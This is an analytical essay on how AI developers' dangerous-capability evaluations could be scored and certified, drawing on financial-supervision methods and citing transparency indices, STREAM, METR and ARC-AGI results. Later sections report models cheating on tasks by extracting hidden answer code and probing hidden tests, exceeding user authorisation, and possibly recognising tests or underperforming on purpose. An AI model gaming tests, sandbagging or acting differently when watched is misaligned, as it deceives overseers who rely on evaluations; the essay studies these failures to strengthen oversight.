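The studies disagree, so it is hard to draw a firm conclusion. Countries may tighten supervision because their banks are fragile, which would hide any benefit of tightening it. A Z-score based on a few calm years can also make a risky bank look safe. Still, the studies give little support for treating a high total score as a good guide to safety. The 2008 result suggests that some principles may matter more than others, and the ones that stood out concern accurate reporting to outsiders.

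### Scoring AI developers on what they disclose

The closest equivalent in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities created in 2023. It scores companies on 100 indicators worth one point each, such as whether they disclose how much computing power they used to train a model.

For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves, and the ten developers they scored averaged 37. For the second, published in May 2024, they asked developers to submit reports on their own practices. The researchers scored these reports, and the developers could contest the scores. The average rose to 58 across 14 developers, who disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators.

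Scores therefore rose largely because developers were asked for information. A developer could now gain a point by including in its report a fact it had never published. This benefited outsiders, who learned new facts about the companies. It also means that some of the low scores in 2023 reflected what companies had bothered to publish.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the drop does not measure how much less any one company disclosed. But it does show that a good average in one year does not guarantee continued openness.

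The index measures how much developers disclose, not whether their results are accurate. A developer that describes its method and reports a score of 42 on the biology test discloses just as much as if it had reported 57. The index's researchers did not rerun the test, so they cannot tell which score better reflects what the model can do. Disclosure still helps a certifier, because a published method gives outsiders something specific to check and makes a false statement riskier for the company.

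### When does an honest rating pay?

Whether a firm rates itself honestly presumably depends in part on what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose a firm gains G if it overstates its rating and nobody checks. Somebody checks with probability p, and if they do, the firm gains nothing and loses L. An honest rating earns it zero. Overstating then pays when:

(1 − p)G > pL

A firm can expect to gain from overstating if p, the chance of a check, is less than G ÷ (G + L), where G is its gain if there is no check and L is its loss if there is one. If G is 10 and L is 40, the threshold is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. With a 10% chance of a check, the firm can expect to gain 9 and lose 4, a net gain of 5. With a 30% chance, it can expect to gain 7 and lose 12, a net loss of 5.

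The assessor therefore needs to check only one rating in five here, provided that the firm cannot predict which ratings the assessor will choose and that the penalty is four times the gain. But if overstating a rating lets a developer release a model months before its competitors, G might be 160 instead of 10, and the assessor would have to check at least 80% of ratings unless the penalty rose as well.

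This may help explain why the banks' ratings in 2014 were fairly candid. The committee's report did not attach names to the ratings, so a bank could not win customers by giving itself a 4, and it had little to fear from giving itself a 2. Supervisors could impose fines or demand more capital, but the Basel Committee found no uniform strategy for using these tools, and in 2023 it was still urging supervisors to consider more forceful measures. Banks have had more to gain from the internal models that set their capital requirements, and researchers have found evidence of strategic reporting in those models. A developer whose self-rating decides whether it can release a model is in a similar position, so its rating may be less candid than the banks' BCBS 239 ratings were.

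In the model, checks reveal every overstatement. If they reveal only half, the assessor in the first example has to check twice as often, or 40% of the time. An assessor with four business days to test an AI model might well miss half of the overstatements, or more.

It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an overstatement. In practice, a developer can defend its choices as reasonable judgments, for instance by arguing that one attempt per question was a fair way to test its model. If such arguments usually reduce the loss from 40 to 10, a firm expects to gain from overstating as long as the chance of a check is below 50%.

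The people who write the rating may not share the firm's incentives either. A bank's data team that wants a bigger budget has a reason to rate its systems poorly, while the manager who promised to fix them by January has a reason to rate them well, so the rating may depend on which of them writes the first draft.

Sincere optimism is probably the biggest omission. Many of the banks that expected to comply by January 2016 may have believed their own timetables. A larger fine could have made them more careful, but they would not have learned from it how long the work would take. Similarly, a developer's staff may honestly think that 42 is close to the best their model can do on the biology test. They will report 42 however large the penalty for lying, and nobody will discover the mistake unless someone tries harder to get the model to answer.

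## How could principle-based scoring be applied to frontier model evaluations?

No regulator or certifier currently scores frontier model evaluations the way financial authorities score payment systems. The scheme proposed below takes its layers of principles, key considerations and ratings from the PFMI, and its requirements from standards that AI researchers, developers and government institutes have written for other purposes.

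A PFMI rating covers a company's continuing operations, while here an assessor would rate one evaluation, such as the 100 biology questions, of one version of a model.

### Six draft principles

A developer gets from a set of questions to a conclusion about risk in several steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the conclusion. Six principles would cover most of them:

1. Claim and threshold: before the test, the developer states what conclusion the score will support, which scores would support it, and why.
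2. Valid tasks: a model with the ability in question would do well on the tasks, and a model without it would do badly.
3. Adequate elicitation: the developer tries at least as hard to draw out the ability as a capable and determined user would.
4. Sound scoring and statistics: graders apply the rubric accurately, and the conclusion allows for uncertainty in the score.
5. Complete reporting: the developer reports every run that bears on the conclusion, in enough detail for a specialist to judge it.
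6. Access for replication: an assessor can rerun the test on the same version of the model, with the same questions and scoring.

The PFMI's grades of urgency suit a payment system, which will still be running next year. A developer uses an evaluation for one decision, often within weeks, so a repair promised for the spring comes too late. The grades therefore need a new meaning, based on whether a gap could change the developer's conclusion:

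| Rating | What the assessor has found |
|---|---|
| 4 | Any gaps are too small to change the conclusion |
| 3 | The conclusion holds, but only in a narrower form |
| 2 | A gap could reverse the conclusion, and nobody can tell without more testing |
| 1 | A gap leaves the conclusion without support, or the evidence contradicts it |

This makes severity a bit easier to judge, because the assessor often has a number to compare. Suppose the answer key has three mistakes. Correcting them can raise a score from 42 to at most 45, which is still below the threshold of 50, so the assessor can give a 4. If the model had scored 48, the same three mistakes could hide that it had crossed the threshold, and the rating would be 2. But a developer can make all its gaps look harmless by setting a very high threshold, so the assessor has to settle the first principle before rating the others.

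### What existing standards supply

Reporting is the best-covered principle. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for describing chemical and biological tests in a model report, the document a developer publishes about a new model's testing. For each criterion, a report earns one point for meeting it fully, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and zero otherwise. For example, a report earns half a point for stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To earn the full point, it must give the score ranges that would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability, justify them, and state whether the developer chose them before running the test.

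Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. On seven of the 23 criteria they counted, no report earned any credit. No report included an example question, the full elicitation procedure, or a concrete statement of what results would have proved its conclusions wrong, all of which an assessor of the biology test would need.

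STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can comply even when the evaluation it describes is highly flawed. For example, a developer that gave its model one attempt per question could earn full marks on elicitation by clearly reporting this.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for assessing agentic benchmarks, which are tests in which a model uses tools to work through a task instead of just answering a question. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways such a test can go wrong. It lacks task validity if a model can complete the task without the ability being tested, or cannot complete it despite having that ability. It lacks outcome validity if the grading counts failures as successes or the reverse. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity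 and seven had flaws in outcome validity. On one customer service benchmark, a program that returned empty answers passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so doing nothing counted as success.

Most of the flaws that Zhu and colleagues highlight inflated scores. In a test of weapons-related capabilities, an assessor would worry more about flaws that lower scores, such as tasks that nobody could complete. The checklist also helps with these, because it recommends writing an automatic solver to show that the tasks are possible and investigating any easy task that models keep failing. But it is for assessing benchmarks, so it largely doesn't cover how hard a developer tried with a particular model or where the developer set its threshold.

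Governments have also started to write guidance. *Best Practice*, which the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, advises outside evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, record every change they make to a prompt, and check automatic grading against human judgment on a sample of answers. It is of limited use for certification because it does not cover how to build a test or how to interpret the results, the two things a certifier most needs to judge when a developer has designed the test. It also excludes agentic tests and "uplift" studies, which measure whether people perform a task better with a model's help.

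The most demanding text on elicitation comes from a developer. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a claim about what a model can do requires the strongest credible setup, including the tools and budget that a capable user would have. If the score is still rising as the budget grows, the evaluator should report it as a lower bound. The playbook cites a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top budget. OpenAI wrote this as advice to outsiders, but a certifier could reasonably hold the company's own tests to it. The playbook does not settle how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, rather than able to.

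A certifier could draw on the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 for the sixth principle. But AEF-1's conditions concern the evaluator's work, and even if all of them are met, the evaluator could still be examining a poor test.

None of these documents rates an evaluation as a whole. The closest precedent for detailed scoring of developers is a study of their safety frameworks, the policies in which they publish capability thresholds and promise safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores are for older frameworks, and Anthropic has since replaced the one that was scored.

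The study's method is probably more useful to a certifier than its results. The study gives a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, so a company can dispute a particular judgment. But like STREAM, the method is limited in scope. Stelling and colleagues could check whether a framework described a process, but not whether the process was good or whether the company followed it. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

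Documents also leave out people's reasons. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, combined a scoring rubric with interview questions for everyone from a system's leaders to the people it affects. They tried it on a tool for labelling business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, so it remains untested on frontier models. The interviews would still be worth copying, because a log can show that the model had one attempt at each question, but only the staff can explain who decided that and why.

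### Two of the principles in full

For adequate elicitation, the key considerations, questions and evidence might look like this:

| Key consideration | Question for the developer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the tools, attempts and budget that a capable user could obtain | What would such a user have that the model lacked in the test? | Settings, full logs and cost of each run |
| The developer increases its effort until the score levels off, or reports a lower bound | How did the score change with more attempts and a larger budget? | Scores at several levels of effort |
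| Refusals do not hold the score down | How many questions did the model refuse to answer, and which safeguards were active? | Count of refusals and record of versions tested |
| The developer checks whether the model held back on purpose | Did the model appear to recognise the test? | Samples of the model's written reasoning |
| The staff have enough skill and time | How does the effort compare with the company's work on benchmarks it advertises? | Staff hours, prompts and settings for both |

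The last consideration judges the developer against its own behaviour on other tests. If a company gave its model 32 attempts at each problem on a mathematics benchmark it advertises but only one attempt on the weapons test, it would need a strong justification for the difference, even though it may reasonably say that nobody knows how much elicitation is enough.

Valid tasks need a different kind of evidence, much of it from subject experts:

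| Key consideration | Question for the developer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks represent steps that would otherwise stop a person | Which step does each group of questions cover, and which steps have no questions? | Threat scenario and experts' comments on the questions |
| A model with the ability can succeed | Have people with the ability answered every question under the same conditions? | Experts' scores and a worked answer to each question |
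| A model without the ability cannot succeed | What score does guessing earn, and could the model have seen the answers in training? | Results for guessing and for weak models, and a search of the training data |
| The format can tell models of different strength apart | Do stronger models score higher? | Scores for several models in more than one format |

Reed and colleagues give an example that shows why the last row matters. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models solve problems in laboratory protocols. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. This need not have been gaming, since OpenAI had disclosed its format and SecureBio had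 not yet published its recommendation. But a reader of the first result would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

### A worked rating

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical biology test rates its own evaluation, and an outside assessor then rates it again. The model had scored 42 with a plain prompt and one attempt per question, below the threshold of 50, so the developer concluded that the model could not meaningfully help with biological weapons.

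| Principle | Developer's rating | Assessor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | 4 | 3 |
| Valid tasks | 4 | 4 |
| Adequate elicitation | 3 | 1 |
| Sound scoring and statistics | 4 | 2 |
| Complete reporting | 3 | 4 |
| Access for replication | 4 | 4 |

On the first principle, the developer produces a dated memo showing that it chose the threshold before the test, and the assessor accepts it. But the questions cover only laboratory protocols, and a person might also want the model's help with acquiring materials or planning the work. The assessor gives a 3 because, as far as this principle goes, the conclusion would hold if the developer limited it to protocols.

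The assessor's experts find three wrong answers in the answer key. Because these errors could add at most three points to the score, the developer keeps its rating of 4 for valid tasks.

On elicitation, the developer gave itself a 3 because it had used the same plain prompt for earlier models. The assessor spends a week improving the prompt, adds a search tool and allows several attempts per question, and the model scores 57. The developer objects that a novice would never spend a week on a prompt. The assessor replies that a novice can copy someone else's, which seems the stronger argument because people share such prompts online. The assessor gives a 1 because the evidence now contradicts the claim that the model is below the threshold.

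The developer's 4 for statistics overlooks the size of the test. If the 100 questions are a sample of the many that experts could have written, the standard error of the score is:

√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points on either side, or roughly 32 to 52. The developer cannot rule out a true score above 50, even with its own weak elicitation. The assessor gives a 2 and calculates that a score of 42% would need about 150 questions before the interval fell below the threshold. (The assessor's 57 is also uncertain, with an interval from about 47 to 67. It does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold, but the developer can no longer claim that it hasn't.)

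The developer scored itself too low on reporting. It gave itself a 3 because it withheld example questions from its public report for security reasons. Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for leaving out sensitive details if it shares them with an independent party and that party vouches for them in the report. The assessor has read the questions and is willing to vouch for them, so the rating becomes a 4.

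The last rating is also a 4, because the assessor received the right version of the model, the questions and the scoring code. The assessor reran the original procedure and got 44, close enough to 42. The test still failed, even though the developer reported its result honestly and reproducibly.

The assessor should have more than one person make these judgments. Reed and colleagues had two analysts score most evaluations independently, settled disagreements as a group, and sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them. A certifier could do the same and publish any disagreement that remained.

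The assessor could also review the test earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that reviews of a test's method are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design. An early review would probably have caught the problem of allowing only one attempt per question. But an assessor who helps design the test must later rate its own advice.

### Why the ratings should not be averaged

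The developer's ratings average 3.67 and the assessor's average 3. Neither figure tells a buyer that the evaluation cannot support its conclusion.

Now suppose that the developer narrows its claim to laboratory protocols and adds enough questions to satisfy the statistician, but still gives the model one attempt at each. It now has five scores of 4 and one of 1, and its average rises to 3.5:

(4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 6 = 3.5

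An evaluation that scored 3 on every principle would average only 3, although its conclusion would still hold in a narrower form. Ranking by average therefore puts a useless evaluation above this usable one.

More detailed scoring makes this worse. With n equally weighted criteria, a single 1 among 4s gives an average of 4 − 3/n. That is 3.5 for six criteria, 3.89 for the 28 in STREAM, and 3.95 for the 65 that Stelling and colleagues used. A developer could hide a fatal flaw by persuading the certifier to add criteria that it already meets. Other averages do not solve the problem. The geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low scores, is still 3.17 for the six ratings.

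This happened when Stelling and colleagues scored real companies' safety frameworks. xAI and NVIDIA both received 16% overall, but xAI scored 5% on risk treatment, which covers the safeguards themselves, and NVIDIA scored 14%. xAI made up the difference with higher marks for identifying and analysing risks. Someone deciding whether to rely on either company's safeguards would want to see the risk treatment scores as well as the overall ones.

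Adding up effort has a similar flaw. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from bank capital rules and proposes measuring the hours that experts spend attacking a model, weighted by their independence and access. In his illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1 and an hour with ordinary access counts as 0.2. A thousand hours of typing prompts would count the same as 200 hours with full access, even if prompting could never reveal what examining the internals would. Mehta calls the weights placeholders. He would also give less weight to repeated work, which would help somewhat.

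The better approach is to follow the PFMI, keep the ratings separate, and make the certificate depend on the lowest one. A certifier could refuse to certify any evaluation with a rating of 1 or 2, and state in the certificate the limits behind any rating of 3. In the worked case, the developer could then qualify by adopting the assessor's elicitation, narrowing its claim, adding questions, and accepting the resulting score.

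Under this rule, a developer must pass every principle to be certified. An assessor who knows that a 2 will block the certificate, and perhaps delay a release, will feel pressure to justify a 3. The list of principles also has to stay short, because a principle belongs on it only if failing it would undermine the evaluation's conclusion. Complete reporting is a borderline case, since a badly reported test can still reach the right conclusion, although outsiders would have no way to know.

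### The case for fixed rules

A critic could say that the worked case shows the problem with principles. The developer and the assessor argued over whether a novice would spend a week on a prompt, and a more timid assessor might have conceded. If a rule had required a search tool and at least ten attempts per question, anyone could have seen from the log that the developer broke it. Different certifiers would reach the same answer, so developers would gain nothing by looking for a lenient certifier.

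Some evidence supports the worry about consistency. McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep judgment out of STREAM and had five people test a draft on two model reports. Reed and colleagues still found some subjective judgment unavoidable, and STREAM only covers what a report contains. Deciding whether elicitation was adequate is much harder. Nobody appears to have measured how often qualified assessors would agree on that decision, and a certifier should measure this before selling certificates.

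It is hard to choose the right number for the rule. In the UK institute's cyber test, a rule requiring 10 million tokens would have certified results well below what the model could do, and one requiring 100 million might have too. A developer could also meet the rule exactly with ten careless attempts. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) agree with Schuett and colleagues that detailed rules soon go out of date. They point out that the EU's AI Act requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but gives little guidance on what that entails. (El Filali works for G42, an AI developer, which has an interest in flexible rules.) The US standards agency NIST also does not expect its proposed standard for AI testing to prescribe specific methods, because the methods are changing so quickly.

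Fixed minimums within the principles would answer much of the criticism. The PFMI sets one for recovery time, which is two hours. A certifier could cap the elicitation score at 2 for any evaluation that allows only one attempt per question, without guaranteeing a 4 to evaluations that meet the minimum. OpenAI already uses a minimum of this kind. It asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent, so that nobody relies only on a stripped-down setup. The certifier would have to revise the minimums every few months.

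Some requirements can be rules, because they do not depend on what the model can do. A developer should record when it set its threshold, keep its logs and count refusals whatever it is testing. Government institutes have not settled which requirements should be rules. UK AISI's report on a discussion among members of the international network lists the flexibility of report templates as an open question.

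### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

The PFMI method works partly because financial authorities have power over the firms. A payment system that is marked down for withholding a document has to accept the rating. Most frontier developers, however, admit assessors voluntarily, so a developer that is marked down for withholding its logs can decline to renew the assessor's contract.

Mehta's scheme for frontier AI has the same problem. Neither of the two US agencies he would put in charge can require developers to report incidents. The EU may become an exception. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that welcomed the proposal, draft EU rules would let evaluators examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the systems it runs on. Evaluators would get every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

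Finance also has far more outcomes to learn from. Payment systems suffer outages and borrowers default every year, so a supervisor eventually finds out whether a firm that looked sound really was. Even so, economists disagree about whether compliance with the Basel Core Principles makes banks safer. The biology test concerns an attack that may never happen. If none follows the model's release, the threshold of 50 may have been right, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. A certifier could issue ratings for ten years without learning whether a rating of 4 indicated greater safety than a rating of 2.

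The elicitation rating is a partial exception. After a release, thousands of users try to get more out of the model, and some succeed. If outsiders soon reach 57 with methods that were available at the time of the test, the developer's 42 was too low and a rating of 4 for elicitation was a mistake. A certifier could track how often this happens to each developer and assessor, but it could not use that record to judge whether 50 was the right threshold.

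Payment systems also change slowly enough for an annual assessment to make sense. In AI, both the models and the tests change much faster. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", meaning that models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. Mehta's scheme sets a review period of a few weeks to a few quarters, instead of the several years common in banking.

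A certificate would therefore have to lapse when the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools. The assessor would not need to repeat everything, since a new search tool, for instance, affects elicitation but not the answer key. Even so, if an independent evaluation often takes 20 business days, as AEF-1 suggests, a developer that updates its model every month would be uncertified for most of the year.

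Finally, a model may recognise that somebody is testing it. Payment system staff can prepare for an inspection, but their servers do not recover any faster because an assessor is watching. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, the model answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that Apollo found signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the control condition. An assessor can look for such signs in the model's written reasoning and mark the evaluation down when they appear. If there are none, the model may still have noticed the test without writing that down.

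## How can a developer influence the result by designing the test?

Even when a model doesn't recognise a test, its score depends on decisions that people made beforehand. In the hypothetical biology test, the same model scored 42 or 57 on the same 100 questions, and nobody falsified anything either time. A developer makes at least nine kinds of choice that can move a result like this:

| Choice | How it can make a model look less dangerous | Trace it leaves |
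|---|---|---|
| Claim | Drawing a broad conclusion from a narrow test | Mismatch between the tasks and the conclusion |
| Tasks | Omitting or discarding tasks the model does well | Earlier drafts and lists of removed tasks |
| Elicitation | Using a plain prompt, or testing a version that refuses to answer | Prompts, staff hours and refusal counts |
| Attempts | Allowing one try where a user would have many | Number of runs in the logs |
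| Surrounding software | Leaving out memory or tools that the product has | Settings of the test and of the product |
| Scoring | Counting doubtful runs as failures | Versions of the rubric and logs of the doubtful runs |
| Threshold | Setting it high, or reinterpreting it later | Dated versions of the safety policy |
| Stopping | Ending the tests once the score is low enough | Original test plan and dates of all runs |
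| Publication | Leaving out unwelcome runs or findings | Difference between the logs and the report |

A developer that makes one of these choices to improve its result is gaming the test. It may also make the same choice by honest mistake, for example because nobody realised that a search tool would help. Or it may do so through motivated judgment, where people demand less evidence for an answer they would welcome. A tester who decides a week before launch that one attempt per question is probably enough may sincerely believe it. The logs will record the single attempt but usually not the reason for it.

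### The claim and the tasks

At launch, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. As one piece of evidence, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its user authorised. OpenAI drew on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to design the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond what its user authorised 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

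Testing for a failure that has already happened makes sense, but the result supports a claim about that kind of situation, and "most aligned" covers many others. The number of runs also matters, because a model that oversteps 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without doing so. A reader can often spot an overly broad claim without special access by comparing its wording with the tasks.

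Changes to the tasks are harder for outsiders to see. Suppose the model has scored 57 out of 100 on the biology test, and the developer looks for flawed questions only among those the model answered correctly. It discards 15 that seem ambiguous, which lowers the score to 42 out of 85, or 49%, just under the threshold. Removing all 15 may be justified, but the questions the model got wrong probably have similar flaws that the developer didn't look for.

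Tests sometimes need large corrections. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. The dated changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. A developer that edits a private test could keep the same kind of record.

With FrontierMath, too, a developer has access to the tasks. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it was to receive only the problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but did not get permission until ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model. Many of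 the contributing mathematicians had not known about the arrangement.

OpenAI then reported a record score for o3 on the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had already received many of the problems and solutions. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. He added that developers themselves benefit from uncontaminated tests.

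None of these accounts offers evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer with access to the tasks could benefit without training on the answers. It could compare several candidate models on the known problems and release the best, or learn which areas of mathematics to work on. A holdout set of 50 problems would reveal only a large effect. If a model solves about half of the problems, chance alone could produce a gap of 15 percentage points between its scores on 250 known problems and 50 unseen ones.

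### Elicitation and repeated attempts

Elicitation leaves plenty of records, but a certifier needs something to compare them with. Stelling and colleagues scored one company's safety framework 50% on this point. The framework listed prompt engineering, further training and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but it did not explain whether these would match what an attacker would try.

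Developers sometimes acknowledge that they may have missed something. Reed and colleagues quote the caveat that evaluations are "a lower bound for potential capabilities". The caveat is honest, but it weakens a low score as evidence of safety. If a model's score of 42 is only a lower bound, the model might be capable of 57, so the score can't establish that it is below a threshold of 50.

The number of attempts can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20% of independent attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

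1 − (1 − 0.2)^k

For ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If the threshold is success on half of the tasks, the model is far below it with one attempt per task and far above it with ten. It would succeed on 49% of tasks with three attempts and 59% with four, so whoever chooses between three and four attempts in the test plan decides whether the model crosses the threshold.

Extra attempts often raise a model's score less than they would if the attempts were independent. For example, a model that always completes the same fifth of the tasks and never completes the rest will score 20% however many attempts it gets. A certifier can run each task repeatedly to see how much the model's success varies.

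The right number of attempts depends on the task. One may be realistic if failure is expensive or if the user cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Ten would suit many hacking tasks, because the user can run the code and see if it works. A developer has the same incentive to report only the rate for single attempts when it tests its safeguards. If a filter independently blocks 80% of dangerous requests, at least one of ten attempts will get through 89% of the time.

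### The surrounding software

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model instructions, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can affect the result.

GPT-5.6 Sol initially scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other summarises long conversations so that the model doesn't lose the start.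 The score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
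|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Astra's two headline scores come from different test setups. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter, on which Astra scored 99.9%, to see what a model can do with its developer's own features. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, when the like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%.

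OpenAI didn't design this benchmark, and it had a good argument for changing the harness, since its customers use the model with those settings. But the argument applies equally to tests where the developer wants a low score. If a company ran its biology test in a harness that discarded the model's reasoning, a certifier could reasonably ask why the company had left out a feature it considers necessary elsewhere.

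Such a choice can move a model across a safety threshold. One task in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 had a threshold of a 100-fold speedup. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, well above the 300-fold level associated with about 40 hours of expert work. The 427-fold figure comes from Anthropic's own system card, the report published with a model. If Anthropic had left out the experimental run, its critics would have had much less evidence.

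### Which runs count as successes

An evaluator can also reach very different results from the same runs. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also used exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

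METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and each rule has a problem. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, but it assumes that the model could not have completed the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding an answer it was supposed to work out. If METR discards the cheating runs, it has no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

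How to score a run in which the model breaks into the scoring system depends on what the test is for. The break-in is little evidence of whether the model can write good software, but it is evidence that the model can break into computer systems. A cybersecurity evaluation that counted such runs as failures might miss the ability it was meant to measure.

METR designed this test and published all three figures, but considered none of them robust. It instead relied on the general trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer that ran the test itself could have reported only 11.3 hours to a regulator, or only 270 hours to customers, and defended either choice. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so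 the record should include the instructions as well as the scoring rule.

Some scoring changes go against the developer's interests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a corrected score on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. An improved check found 11 cases where the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still answered eight of them correctly, and Anthropic lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The change is tiny, but readers can see what Anthropic changed and why.

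### Thresholds that developers set and judge themselves

A developer can change the consequences of a score without changing the score itself. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards when a model reaches a High or Critical level of dangerous ability. In *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI judged the model very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and said it expected later models to reach High soon.

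In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. This was a cautious choice because it activated safeguards that OpenAI could have argued were unnecessary.

The dispute was over which safeguards a High rating required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the required protections against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or hides what it can do. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law GPT-5.3-Codex AI model watchdog claims* (2026), OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI's view was that the protections were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred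 "in conjunction with" the ability to operate independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reports that critics were questioning OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard again in July.

OpenAI may well have meant this from the beginning. It is hard to write an unambiguous policy for models that nobody has built yet. But OpenAI wrote the requirement, interpreted it, and judged whether the model had enough autonomy to trigger it. It published the clarification in the safety report for the same model that the requirement might have covered. Internal drafts from before the model existed would be much better evidence of what the company originally meant.

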